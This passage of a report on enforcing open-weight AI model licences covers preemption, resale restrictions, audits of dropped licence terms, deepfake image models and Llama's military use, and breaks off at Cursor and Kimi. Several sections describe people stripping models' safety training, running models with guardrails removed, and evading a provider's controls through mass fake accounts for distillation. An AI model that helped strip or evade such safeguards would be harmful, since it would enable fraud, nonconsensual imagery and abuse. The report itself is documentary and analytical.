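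Like the material in all three cases, a model's weights are valuable, and their distributor probably has no copyright in them. Under *ProCD*, Meta could sue a company that had clicked "I Accept". Under *Genius*, the result would depend on how far the broken term served to control copying. *X Corp.* is the most dangerous precedent for a public licence like Llama's, which Meta offers to everyone on the same terms. But a licence that Meta negotiates separately with a company above the 700-million-user cap would probably be safe, since Alsup excluded that kind of contract from his ruling.

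Meta's licence sends disputes to California, where the law is unsettled. Henderson and Lemley say that the Ninth Circuit "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach, but they also quote a 2017 survey by the law professor Guy Rub that counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts that accept it. Other judges do not have to follow *X Corp.*, because it is a trial court's decision. But a court that follows *ProCD* could still adopt Alsup's test, because *ProCD* did not rule on conflict preemption.

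The preemption argument also has a weak point. The Copyright Act preempts claims only over the kind of material that copyright deals with. The argument therefore works only if weights are close enough to copyright's subject matter for preemption to apply, yet still unprotected. Courts often treat facts and databases this way. But in 2004 the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas lie outside copyright's subject matter, so the Act did not preempt a claim for taking one. If weights are just a procedure, as Henderson and Lemley say, a developer could argue that the Act does not preempt contract claims over them either. Henderson and Lemley consider the 2004 decision a mistake, though they acknowledge that no court has decided whether machine-generated text is within copyright's subject matter.

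### Which terms have the best chance?

Bans on competing are probably the least likely terms to be enforced. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences, for example, forbid using the models' output to improve other language models. This is very close to *Genius*, because Meta uses a contract to control what other people make from output it does not own. A court might also refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce the ban. Companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with, but courts are more suspicious of a company that deals only with people who promise not to compete.

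Copyright would not help much here. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court held that a software company had misused its copyright by making customers promise not to develop competing software for 99 years. Henderson and Lemley also point out that California, whose law governs the Llama licence, voids noncompete agreements, although a court might not apply that rule to a model licence. Judges may also have little sympathy for a company that trains on other people's writing, says this is fair use, and then forbids others to train on its model's output.

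Bans on harmful uses have a better chance of being enforced because they concern what the user does to other people. Henderson and Lemley compare them with *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which a clothing company used a photograph of surfers in an advertising campaign and sold copies of the shirts they were wearing. The Ninth Circuit let the surfers' claim proceed because it concerned the use of their identities rather than the copying of a photograph. A developer could similarly say that it objects to fraud or impersonation, not to the copying involved. Alsup himself said that copyright law should not preempt privacy laws.

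A narrow ban, such as one on impersonating real people, would be easier to defend than a vague ban on misleading content. The image company Midjourney once had a term threatening to collect money from users if they infringed other people's copyright and this cost the company money. Henderson and Lemley think the term would probably have failed in court because it was really about copying.

It is harder to tell whether a court would enforce the Llama policy's bans on lawful activities. A ban on running an electricity grid has nothing to do with copying, so the *Genius* argument is weaker against it. But a judge who enforces a ban on fraud because fraud is harmful has less reason to stop a power company from using Llama to run a grid, which is legal and useful. Henderson and Lemley make the related point that blanket bans on medical diagnosis may do more harm than good.

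Promises to pay are the terms least likely to be preempted by copyright law. Receiving payment is not one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, so most courts treat a claim for an agreed price as different from a copyright claim. Even the Second and Sixth Circuits, the most willing to preempt contracts, have allowed such claims. A promise to pay for copying material that has no copyright still carries some risk, and Judge Alsup counted X's wish to be paid for its data against X.

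However, the user must have promised to pay. A company that exceeds the revenue limit in Mistral's Modified MIT licence and uses the model anyway has not agreed to any price. Mistral would have to show that the company infringed a copyright or broke a promise not to use the model. *ProCD* would help, since it upheld a ban on commercial use, but *Genius* and *X Corp.* would not. If the company signs a commercial licence and then fails to pay, Mistral has an ordinary debt claim. The same applies to Meta's user cap, which sets no price.

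### Hacking and anti-circumvention laws

The federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act probably wouldn't help developers much in enforcing their terms. It forbids people to break the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, but nobody has to break a lock to get a model that its developer has published. A developer might argue that the model's safety training is itself a lock on copyrighted text stored inside the model. But in 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that getting around such guardrails, including by retraining the model, is not circumvention under the Act.

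The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a law against hacking. For years many courts also applied it to people who had only broken a website's rules. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people with lawful access to a computer do not violate the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Some scholars suggest that removing a model's safeguards could still count as unauthorised access to the part of the model that answers dangerous questions. Henderson and Lemley find this far-fetched when the developer has already given the user the whole file.

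Other claims have similar problems. Under California law, a claim for interfering with someone's computers requires harm to the computers or to the owner's rights in them, but a person who runs a downloaded model uses their own machine. A developer also can't easily claim that a file it has made public is a trade secret.

### Why restrictions rarely follow goods to later owners

People often feel that anyone who receives a model with rules attached should have to obey them. The law works this way for land, where an owner can sell a field on the condition that nobody builds on it, and the restriction, called a servitude, may bind every later owner. *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008) traces how courts came to resist the same arrangement for movable goods.

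An English court accepted servitudes on goods (restrictions that bind later owners) in 1858, but later courts rejected them. In *Taddy v. Sterious* (1904), a tobacco company printed minimum prices on its packets, with a notice that anyone who accepted the goods agreed to those prices. Sterious bought the tobacco from a wholesaler, knew about the notice, and sold it for less. The court refused to enforce the price, saying that "conditions of this kind do not run with goods". Another English court said the same that year about a price printed inside boxes of heel pads for shoes.

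American courts reached similar conclusions. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher had printed a notice in a novel saying that selling it for less than a dollar would infringe its copyright. The Supreme Court held that copyright did not give the publisher the power to set the price of later sales. In a 1911 case about medicine, the Court said that any control a manufacturer had over later sales had to come from an agreement.

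These precedents are not conclusive for AI models. The sellers in all these cases were trying to fix prices, and Van Houweling thinks it is hard to tell whether the judges objected to the price-fixing or to attaching conditions to goods. American courts have also enforced some restrictions on patented products. Because using a model involves copying it, a developer that did hold copyright in its model would be in a stronger position than a publisher trying to control the resale of a printed book.

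Van Houweling identifies three reasons for the courts' reluctance, and all three apply to model licences. First, later owners may not know about or understand a restriction. Second, a restriction may outlast its usefulness, and several incompatible ones may accumulate on the same thing. Wikipedia's original licence, for example, prevented people from combining its articles with text under some other free licences, and a model built from several others can have the same problem. Third, restrictions can hurt people who had no part in the deal. The makers of McAfee antivirus software once forbade customers to publish reviews or test results without permission, which kept the public from learning about the software's faults. Henderson and Lemley worry that Llama's ban on removing safety measures could similarly discourage safety research, since it makes no exception for researchers acting in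 good faith.

Unlike the price-fixing terms, harmful-use bans are meant to protect outsiders. A ban on making fake nude images of real people benefits the people in the images, whereas a minimum price for tobacco benefits mainly the manufacturer. This is a good reason for courts to be more willing to enforce the bans, but it does not solve the problem of later owners who have never heard of them.

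Van Houweling is less worried about licences that only relax copyright. Creative Commons licences, for example, let people copy a photograph if they credit the photographer. Since copying it would otherwise be illegal, the requirement takes away no freedom the user already had. Microsoft's licence for its Vista operating system worries her more because it forbade things that copyright law allows. If weights have no copyright, every model licence raises the same concern. Anyone could lawfully copy the model without a licence, so even a requirement to keep a copyright notice would be an extra burden.

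Scholars disagree about whether courts should start letting sellers bind later owners of goods. Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, argue that they should, and think existing registries and new technology could give buyers notice. Giving notice would be fairly easy for AI models, since a licence can be distributed in the same folder as the weights and shown on the download page. D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-Wrapped Property*, finds that firms already use contracts to restrict future owners of ordinary goods, and that courts have mostly missed the significance of this.

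### The case for enforcement

The argument that a court would enforce a model licence is strongest when a company has clicked "I Accept". The contract is probably valid, many courts follow *ProCD*, and a judge may welcome a reason to stop a dangerous use. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms could well be enforceable here. They also note that a company may obey a doubtful term to avoid an expensive lawsuit that it would probably win.

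A policy argument also supports enforcing some of the bans. The First Amendment prevents American governments from prohibiting much hate speech and disinformation, but a developer can forbid these uses by contract. Many machine learning researchers want developers to attach such terms consistently. McDuff and colleagues, whose work Henderson and Lemley cite, propose standard clauses that each developer could adapt, with software tools to support them. Standard clauses would help with notice by making the terms easier to find and understand, but they would not bind someone who never agreed to them, and would not create copyright in the weights.

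Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, since a statute binds everyone and elected representatives can debate it. California's AI Transparency Act combines statute and licence. It requires some developers to include a licence term that keeps AI-generated content identifiable, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the feature that identifies it. The Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system, so this duty does not depend on the contract alone.

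Developers also have reasons to avoid a test case. Many train their models on material from websites whose terms forbid it. If a developer persuades a court that posted terms are binding, those websites can use the decision against it. If the developer loses, the ruling may weaken every other developer's terms.

### Outside the United States

Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law, similar to those raised under American law. But preemption comes from the relationship between American federal and state law, so a developer suing outside the United States may find it easier to enforce a contract.

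In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice took a very different view from *Genius*. PR Aviation ran a price-comparison site and took flight data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept terms that banned this. The court held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a database, the EU's database rules do not prevent its owner from restricting its use by contract. National law can still limit such terms. By analogy, a European court might well enforce a licence for unprotected weights against someone who had clicked "accept". The ruling does not help a developer against people who never agreed, and in England *Taddy* makes it harder to bind them through a notice on the goods.

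Indian courts could refuse to enforce bans on competing because Indian contract law voids agreements that are against public policy, according to *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's “The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use”*, a post on the Indian legal blog SpicyIP. The post describes preemption as irrelevant in India.

### Three companies that break the same rule

Suppose three American electricity companies use Llama 4 to help manage city grids, a use Meta's policy forbids. The first clicked "I Accept" on Meta's website, the second downloaded a copy that a stranger had uploaded without the licence, and the third rents the model from a hosting company.

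Meta can sue the company that clicked "I Accept" for breach of contract. The company would probably argue that copyright law preempts the claim, but this is a fairly weak defence because Meta is objecting to the management of a grid, not to copying. If Meta wins, it can end the licence and ask for an injunction ordering the company to stop. Meta is unlikely to get much money, because the model was free, so it has lost no sale, and anyone harmed by a blackout is a third party. An anonymous reader commenting on SpicyIP's article estimates that damages for breaking a use policy would usually be zero for this reason. That is a weak source, but Henderson and Lemley also doubt that developers have useful remedies. Meta's best claim for money would arise if people harmed by a blackout sued it, because the company promised in the licence to cover Meta's costs from such claims.

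Meta could argue that the electricity company, which has the re-uploaded copy, accepted the licence by using the model. The company would answer that it never saw the licence and never dealt with Meta. Sending it the terms now would probably not help Meta much, since the company already has the file and needs nothing more from Meta. Sterious won despite knowing about the tobacco company's notice. Meta could sue the stranger for leaving out the licence, but even if Meta found the stranger and won, the electricity company would keep its copy.

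This company would be the most affected if a court decided that copyright covers weights. It would then need permission to copy the model, and would probably find it only in Meta's licence. Meta could sue for infringement without proving that the company had agreed to anything. If the company relied on the licence as a defence, it would have to accept the terms. The ban on managing a grid might still be only a promise, since, like the ban on bots in the World of Warcraft case, it has little to do with copying.

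If a company that hosts Llama for customers has accepted the licence, Meta's contract is with that company. Meta can argue that the company broke its promise not to allow others to violate the use policy. The company may reply that it did not know what its customer was doing, and that Meta does not require it to include the policy's bans in its own contracts. Meta's most useful remedy is to threaten to end the company's licence, which would put pressure on a business that wants to keep offering Llama.

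Meta probably cannot sue the electricity company directly, unless the company accepted Meta's terms when it signed up or its contract with the hosting company gives Meta a right to enforce them. But if the hosting company's own rules include Meta's bans, it can close the account without going to court. The electricity company could then download a copy of the model and run it itself.

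## How often are the terms ignored?

People who build on open-weight models usually leave out the licence text, credit or list of banned uses that the licence requires, and they often release the result under a more permissive licence. Researchers know far less about how often people use a model for something its licence forbids, because such use can leave no public trace, for example when an electricity company runs a grid with Llama. Anyone can check the code that programmers share on GitHub, so most of the large studies compare the licence on a model's page with the licence on the software or new models made from it.

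### From models to software projects

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured licence drift, the loss or loosening of a model's terms as it passes from one user to the next. They collected the records of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes". They then searched GitHub for Python files that named one of these models, and parsed the code to confirm that it loaded the model rather than mentioning it in a comment. This left about 136,000 projects, which used 6,999 of the models. They identified the licences in each project with a scanning program and applied a set of rules to determine whether those licences conflicted with the model's.

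The audit's two best-known figures, 35.5% and 0.4%, measure different things. The first is the share of links, each being one project's use of one model, in which the project's licence conflicted with the model's. There were 128,568 such conflicts among 362,424 links, nearly always because the project's licence was more permissive. The second covers only links from models with a "machine-learning licence", a category that includes the Llama licences and the RAILs, and is the share in which the project also had a licence of that kind. At least 110,000 links, about 30% of the total, came from such models, and they account for 86% of all the conflicts.

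The 0.4% figure measures how many projects retained their model's licence terms. It does not show how many obeyed them, since a project can break terms it has retained, or drop them without doing anything they ban. The 64.5% of links outside the 35.5% may not all comply either. Most of them run from permissive models to permissive projects, and the rules did not check whether those projects kept the notices that MIT and Apache 2.0 require.

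The 35.5% also depends heavily on the rule that a project must include a machine-learning model's terms even if the project's own code has a different licence. Without the conflicts that begin at machine-learning licences, the rate would fall to about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues also tried two older sets of rules on the same data, neither of which properly accounts for these licences. The European Union's licensing tool found conflicts in 3.2% of links, and rules from an earlier study found them in 1.1%.

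In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced longer chains, from training dataset to model to application. They use the term "licence laundering" for cases where rights and duties are removed or replaced along the way. Of 232,270 chains, 62.3% included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. In the rest, when a model had a machine-learning licence, the application kept it in only 4.2% of cases and had a permissive licence in 77.9%. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a machine-learning licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped that label.

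The later study covers only models that declare their training data (about 7% of models on Hugging Face), and it counts a model once for every chain it appears in, so the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% does not mean that people became more careful. Both studies cover popular models and public code, so neither gives a rate for all use.

Programmers sometimes keep a restrictive licence. In the same chains, 39% of copyleft licences, which require people to share their changes on the same terms, carried over from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that copyleft comes from ordinary software, where compliance tools have supported it for decades, while no tool tracks a model's licence from Hugging Face to GitHub. Some of the 39% may be coincidence, because an application's author may have preferred that type of licence anyway.

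### Missing notices under permissive licences

MIT and Apache 2.0 require very little, so they make a useful comparison. If people dropped licences mainly to escape bans, they would have no reason to drop these two.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or the similar BSD-3-Clause for the full licence text and a copyright notice naming the rights holder. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both items. Of the 16,408 applications studied, 74.2% had both. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, only 7 of 462 models and datasets had both.

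This is probably because GitHub users normally add a licence file to each project, while developers on Hugging Face usually name a licence at the top of the model's page without uploading its text.

A developer who leaves the licence text out of their own model does not breach their own licence, so the 95.8% mostly measures careless publishing. But the omission makes it harder for anyone who reuses the model to comply. For example, the popular text-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label but no licence text, so the 907 applications the researchers found using it had no text to copy.

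To test whether users complied, Jewitt and colleagues looked at the few models that had both items. They found 2,104 links from these models to applications, and the application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of them (5.75%). This figure is less certain than the 95.8%. The researchers searched for the exact wording of the notice, ignoring only punctuation and capital letters, so they would have missed a credit that was worded differently. They also searched only files with likely names. Full scans of 380 applications showed that this shortcut missed every licence in 15% of them.

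Even if the true rate were several times higher, most applications would still leave out a notice that is easy to include. This suggests neglect, since nobody gains anything by deleting the MIT licence. Licensing problems are also common in ordinary software. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found incompatible licences in 73% of 1,846 GitHub projects.

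### Down the family tree

People also post altered versions of models, known as derivative models, and others alter those. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared the licence labels of parent and derivative in 320,065 pairs, and the labels differed in 15% of them (about 48,000).

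These changes mostly go in one direction, which would not happen if they were random mistakes. Laufer and colleagues could arrange the 20 most common licences in a single order so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The Gemma, Llama and RAIL licences were mostly near the beginning, with Apache 2.0, several Creative Commons licences and the copyleft GPL towards the end. Gemma's licence changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT. The researchers had expected commercial restrictions to persist, and they suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued.

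This is stronger evidence of a breach than the GitHub audits provide. A retrained model normally contains its parent's altered weights, so anyone who posts it is distributing the original developer's work. The earlier Gemma terms required distributors to supply a copy of the agreement and pass on the bans, and an Apache 2.0 label does neither.

Licence labels can mislead because Hugging Face's records give each model only one. A study based only on labels could count Nvidia's safety model, which is based on Gemma 3, as having dropped Google's terms, although Nvidia passes them on. The fact that 85% of derived models kept their parent model's label is not strong evidence of compliance either, because most labelled models have permissive licences.

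Many models have no licence label, so counts based on labelled models might understate how often terms are ignored. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, trained a program to predict missing licences from a model's technical settings and tags. Adding the predicted licences raised the share of incompatible licence patterns between models and those derived from them from 34.8% to 36.8%. About a fifth of the incompatible patterns went from a restricted AI licence to an ordinary one. The unlabelled models therefore seem to have much the same problems as the labelled ones, although a predicted label cannot establish what permission anyone actually gave.

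Although derivatives drift towards permissive licences, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that licences allowing open use have lost share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable use policies. A larger share of downloads therefore comes with a list of banned uses, which the next person to pass the model on may well leave out.

### From a changed label to a breach

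Suppose a programmer writes a Python program that uses Stable Diffusion to design birthday cards, and publishes the code on GitHub under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's original licence is a RAIL, so anyone who distributes the model must pass on its restrictions on use. But the project doesn't include the model's weights, which the program downloads from Hugging Face the first time someone runs it. The programmer owns the code and can license it under MIT. Because they haven't distributed the model, they may have no duty to pass on the restrictions.

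An audit would still record that a RAIL had turned into MIT. The table compares this project with two others.

| What happens | What an audit records | Duty to pass on the terms | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer publishes code that downloads the model | RAIL replaced by MIT | Probably not broken | No |
| The programmer includes the weights but leaves out the RAIL | RAIL replaced by MIT | Broken | No |
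| The programmer includes the weights and the RAIL, and a user makes fake nude pictures of a colleague | RAIL kept | Kept | Yes |

The audits cannot distinguish the first project from the second, and they would count the third as a success. The answer for the first project can also change if the programmer turns it into a public website, because some licences, including DeepSeek's from 2023, define distribution to include running a model as a service.

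Jewitt and colleagues take a stricter view of the first project. They read machine-learning licences as commonly requiring an application to include the model's terms, whatever licence covers the application's own code. Their scanner could detect several licences in one project, so it would usually have found a copy of the RAIL next to the MIT licence. The 0.4% is therefore good evidence that programmers almost never tell their users about a model's restrictions. The researchers did not examine what the projects were for, so the figure does not show whether the other 99.6% did anything harmful.

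Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether a conflict between licence labels is a real breach, because they asked the developers responsible. They traced 68,778 supply chains and found a conflict in 52%. Under their strict rules, a missing licence can count as a conflict, and an MIT project that uses an Apache 2.0 model does count as one, because the two licences differ on patents and notices. They then reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not answered the other 40 when the paper was written.

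Only 20 projects replied, and 11 of them agreed that there was a problem. Wang and colleagues had chosen popular, active projects whose conflicts looked easy to fix, so the result can't be applied to the whole 52%. Still, nearly half of those that replied rejected the finding, which is a reason not to treat every conflict as a breach. Six of the 11 confirmed cases involved Llama 2 or a RAIL, and the developers had already fixed four of those. Their quick response suggests that they had overlooked the licence rather than deliberately broken it.

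Uncertainty about what licences mean may partly explain why people ignore them. Wang and colleagues also read several hundred discussions about licences. Questions about what a licence meant made up 21% of the discussions on model pages but less than 4% of those on software projects. Half of the licensing issues raised on model pages were still unresolved after two years.

When a copy of a model circulates without its licence, the developer loses some control, even if nobody does anything harmful. The copy can reach users who never agreed to the terms, and the developer probably cannot sue them for breach of contract.

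### Models with their safety training removed

Some people publicly break a licence's rules of conduct by altering a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse and then posting the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 compressed copies, made mostly by other people so that the models would run on ordinary computers. Producers posted about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

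Whether removing a model's safety training breaches its licence depends on the model. Based on 10a Labs' figures, Llama and Qwen models each make up roughly 30% of the total, and Gemma models about 10%. Altering Llama 4 in this way probably breaches Meta's policy, whereas most Qwen models are under Apache 2.0, which allows any modification. The census sorts models by family rather than by licence, so it doesn't show how many of the 3,471 breach their licence terms.

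The people who post these models might not break a licence in any other way. Some users want a model to help with fiction or security research that the original refuses to assist. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or hacking, and the rest as ambiguous.

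Those 411 applications are about the closest available figure to a count of software built for forbidden purposes, since most use policies ban fraud and malware. A published tool is evidence of its author's intent, but not of how many people used it or whether they harmed anyone. Some of the tools may also be built on models with permissive licences and no use policy, so a tool could break the law without breaking the licence.

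### Sexual images of real people

The largest body of evidence on misuse concerns image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models retrained to produce pictures of a particular person. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

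Researchers examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two open-weight image generators, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of the variants imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. These imitations made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants.

The Stable Diffusion policy that Chae and colleagues examined forbids harming other people, and making a sexual image of someone without their consent surely harms them. But a model that imitates an actor could also produce a parody or a fan's poster. Only 257 of the variants had names that marked them as both sexual and aimed at a real person. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hide what their models are for to stay within the websites' rules. On Civitai, almost 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy". People may have made anywhere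 from a few hundred to many thousands of models for a forbidden purpose, depending on how strongly one takes a name or a tag as evidence of that purpose.

Hawkins and colleagues compared the models with the websites' rules, not with the licences of Stable Diffusion and Flux. They also conclude that nobody can count the sexual images made with the models, because people download a model and run it on their own computers. The number of downloads doesn't show how many were made, since one download might produce none or ten thousand.

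Requests give a better idea of what people want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) analyses 4,847 "bounties" on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025, in which users offered rewards for content they wanted. Nearly half explicitly asked for adult content. Requests for deepfakes were a smaller but significant share, and they disproportionately targeted female celebrities. Adult content does not break every licence. Google's policy for Gemma bans it, but a ban on harming others would not obviously cover a sexual picture of an invented person.

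For *Unmoderated by Design*, published in July 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics monitored requests to image-editing programs on Hugging Face's "Spaces", free demonstrations that run in a web browser. It found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the target in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited had any visible moderation of their output. AI Forensics also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces by asking them to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes the safeguards the researchers found as lax.

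These figures describe free public tools, which may attract people whom other services turn away, so they don't give a rate for image editing in general. AI Forensics also did not check the requests against each model's licence. It could count the requests only because the tools ran on a public website, and nobody could have counted them if the same people had downloaded the models.

Civitai eventually banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The reported reasons did not include the licences of the underlying models. Users quickly organised to save the banned models, and more than 5,000 reappeared on another site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Public authorities have also sued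 some deepfake websites.

### Private use

The closest thing to a survey of private use is a scan of computers left open to the internet. For SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, researchers from that security company and another, Censys, looked for machines running open-weight models through Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or at work. Over 293 days they found 175,000 of them in 130 countries. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the owners of hundreds of these machines had explicitly removed the model's guardrails. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne described some of the use as legitimate and some as "obviously criminal".

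The scan did not test compliance with licences, and it missed every machine behind a working firewall, probably including those of most companies that developers would want to check. No published audit estimates how many businesses use Llama for something its policy forbids, or how many banks use DeepSeek models to reject loan applicants under licences that ban fully automated decisions of that kind.

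The commercial terms are just as hard to check. To find out how many companies ignore the revenue limit in Mistral's Modified MIT licence, a researcher would have to know each company's monthly revenue and which model it runs, and private companies often publish neither. Missing credits are also hard to detect, even though the credit line has to appear where users can see it, because without that line users lack the best clue to which model a product runs. Outsiders have identified uncredited models in individual products, as they did with Cursor and Rakuten, but nobody has checked a representative sample.

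It is also unknown whether the terms change anyone's behaviour. A study could compare people who clicked "I Accept" with people who downloaded a copy without the licence, or compare the uses of two similar models under different terms. None of the audits includes either comparison. They can count projects that lost a licence, but not people who read one and obeyed it. For example, an electricity company whose lawyers read Meta's policy and chose a different model would not appear in any of these figures.

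## What have developers done when their terms were broken?

Developers have closed accounts and complained to journalists and politicians, but there is no sign that any has gone to court. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that breaches were common, yet no model creator had sought damages or an injunction over one. News and web searches turned up no such suit between then and December 2026. A private settlement or arbitration could easily go unreported, so developers may have done more than the public record shows.

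Henderson and Lemley found only one sanction, the suspension of accounts on a developer's own service. In 2024, for example, OpenAI said it had disrupted an Iranian misinformation campaign that used its systems.

Even a developer with good records of a breach may look for help outside the courts. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators the lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude models between April and June. Anthropic could produce these figures only because Claude runs on hosted services.

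AI companies also face accusations of training on one another's material, which gives them a reason to be careful about suing. Henderson and Lemley mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-4, and another that OpenAI had trained on Google's YouTube. Google denied training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT's output.

Public authorities have gone further than developers. In August 2024 they filed a complaint in state court on behalf of the people of California against a company called Sol Ecom and others. They sought an injunction and civil penalties, which no developer had done. The complaint described how people had modified open-source image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the authorities did not have to prove that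 anyone had agreed to a model licence.

### Llama and China's military

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report from November 2024, describes a paper that six Chinese researchers published that June. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers retrained a Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

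Reuters says the base model was the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, released in February 2023. But the first LLaMA came out that month, and Llama 2 came out in July. It is therefore unclear which version the researchers used and which licence covered it.

Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company that the United States links to the Chinese military, also described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and help police make decisions.

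Meta's policy forbids military use and espionage. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse. Reuters mentions no further step against the researchers, and notes that Meta has limited ways to enforce its terms because its models are public. China's defence ministry and the institutions did not reply to Reuters.

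Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, played down the danger. She called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) that developers use to train most such models. This comparison is a little misleading, because the trillions of tokens go into making the base model, which Meta had already paid for, and adapting a finished model takes far less material. There are better reasons for caution about ChatBIT. The researchers claimed that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's best at the time, but they did not explain how they had measured this. They also did not say in the paper whether anyone had put the tool into service, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do.

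The episode does show that a use policy can offer little protection against a foreign military. In March 2024, when a US government agency asked about the risks of open models, Meta cited its guides for responsible use and added that the Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Three months later, the ChatBIT paper described one of the prohibited uses in detail.

### Meta's exceptions for the United States and its allies

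The ban on military use also applied to the US armed forces until Meta exempted them. In November 2024, the month of the Reuters report, Meta allowed more than a dozen US agencies and defence contractors to use Llama. According to NDTV, the contractors included Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir.

Meta then extended the exception in stages. From late 2024 it also covered Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States, according to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, by Meta's chief global affairs officer (Kaplan, 2025). In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. The company said it would consider more countries in consultation with the US government.

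The licence doesn't prevent this, since Meta may give some people more permission than others. But the ban on military use was still in the Llama 4 policy of April 2025, so someone who reads only that policy cannot tell that a large part of the Western defence industry is exempt. Meta has invited France and Germany to use Llama for national security, but its licences for several Llama models don't give companies based in the European Union the right to use the versions that handle images. Kaplan does not mention whether the invitation changes that.

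The exceptions mattered to companies such as Lockheed Martin, which would otherwise have taken a legal risk by building a product for the army on a model whose terms forbid military use. The researchers who built ChatBIT went ahead without permission. The ban therefore probably held back American contractors more than Chinese military institutes, at least until Meta waived it.

Kaplan recommends Llama to governments because they can download it, adapt it with secret data and run it without sending that data through an outside AI company. For the same reason, Meta could not see what the Academy of Military Science was doing.

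The exceptions might also weaken Meta's position if it ever asked a court to enforce the ban. A defendant could argue that Meta does not object to military use in itself, since it permits such use by governments it supports. Meta could reply that whether military use is dangerous or acceptable depends on who the user is. That is a reasonable answer, but the court would then be enforcing a private company's judgment about which governments should be allowed to use its models for military purposes.

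### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor sells a popular program for writing code with AI. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2. The launch post did not mention that the model was based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

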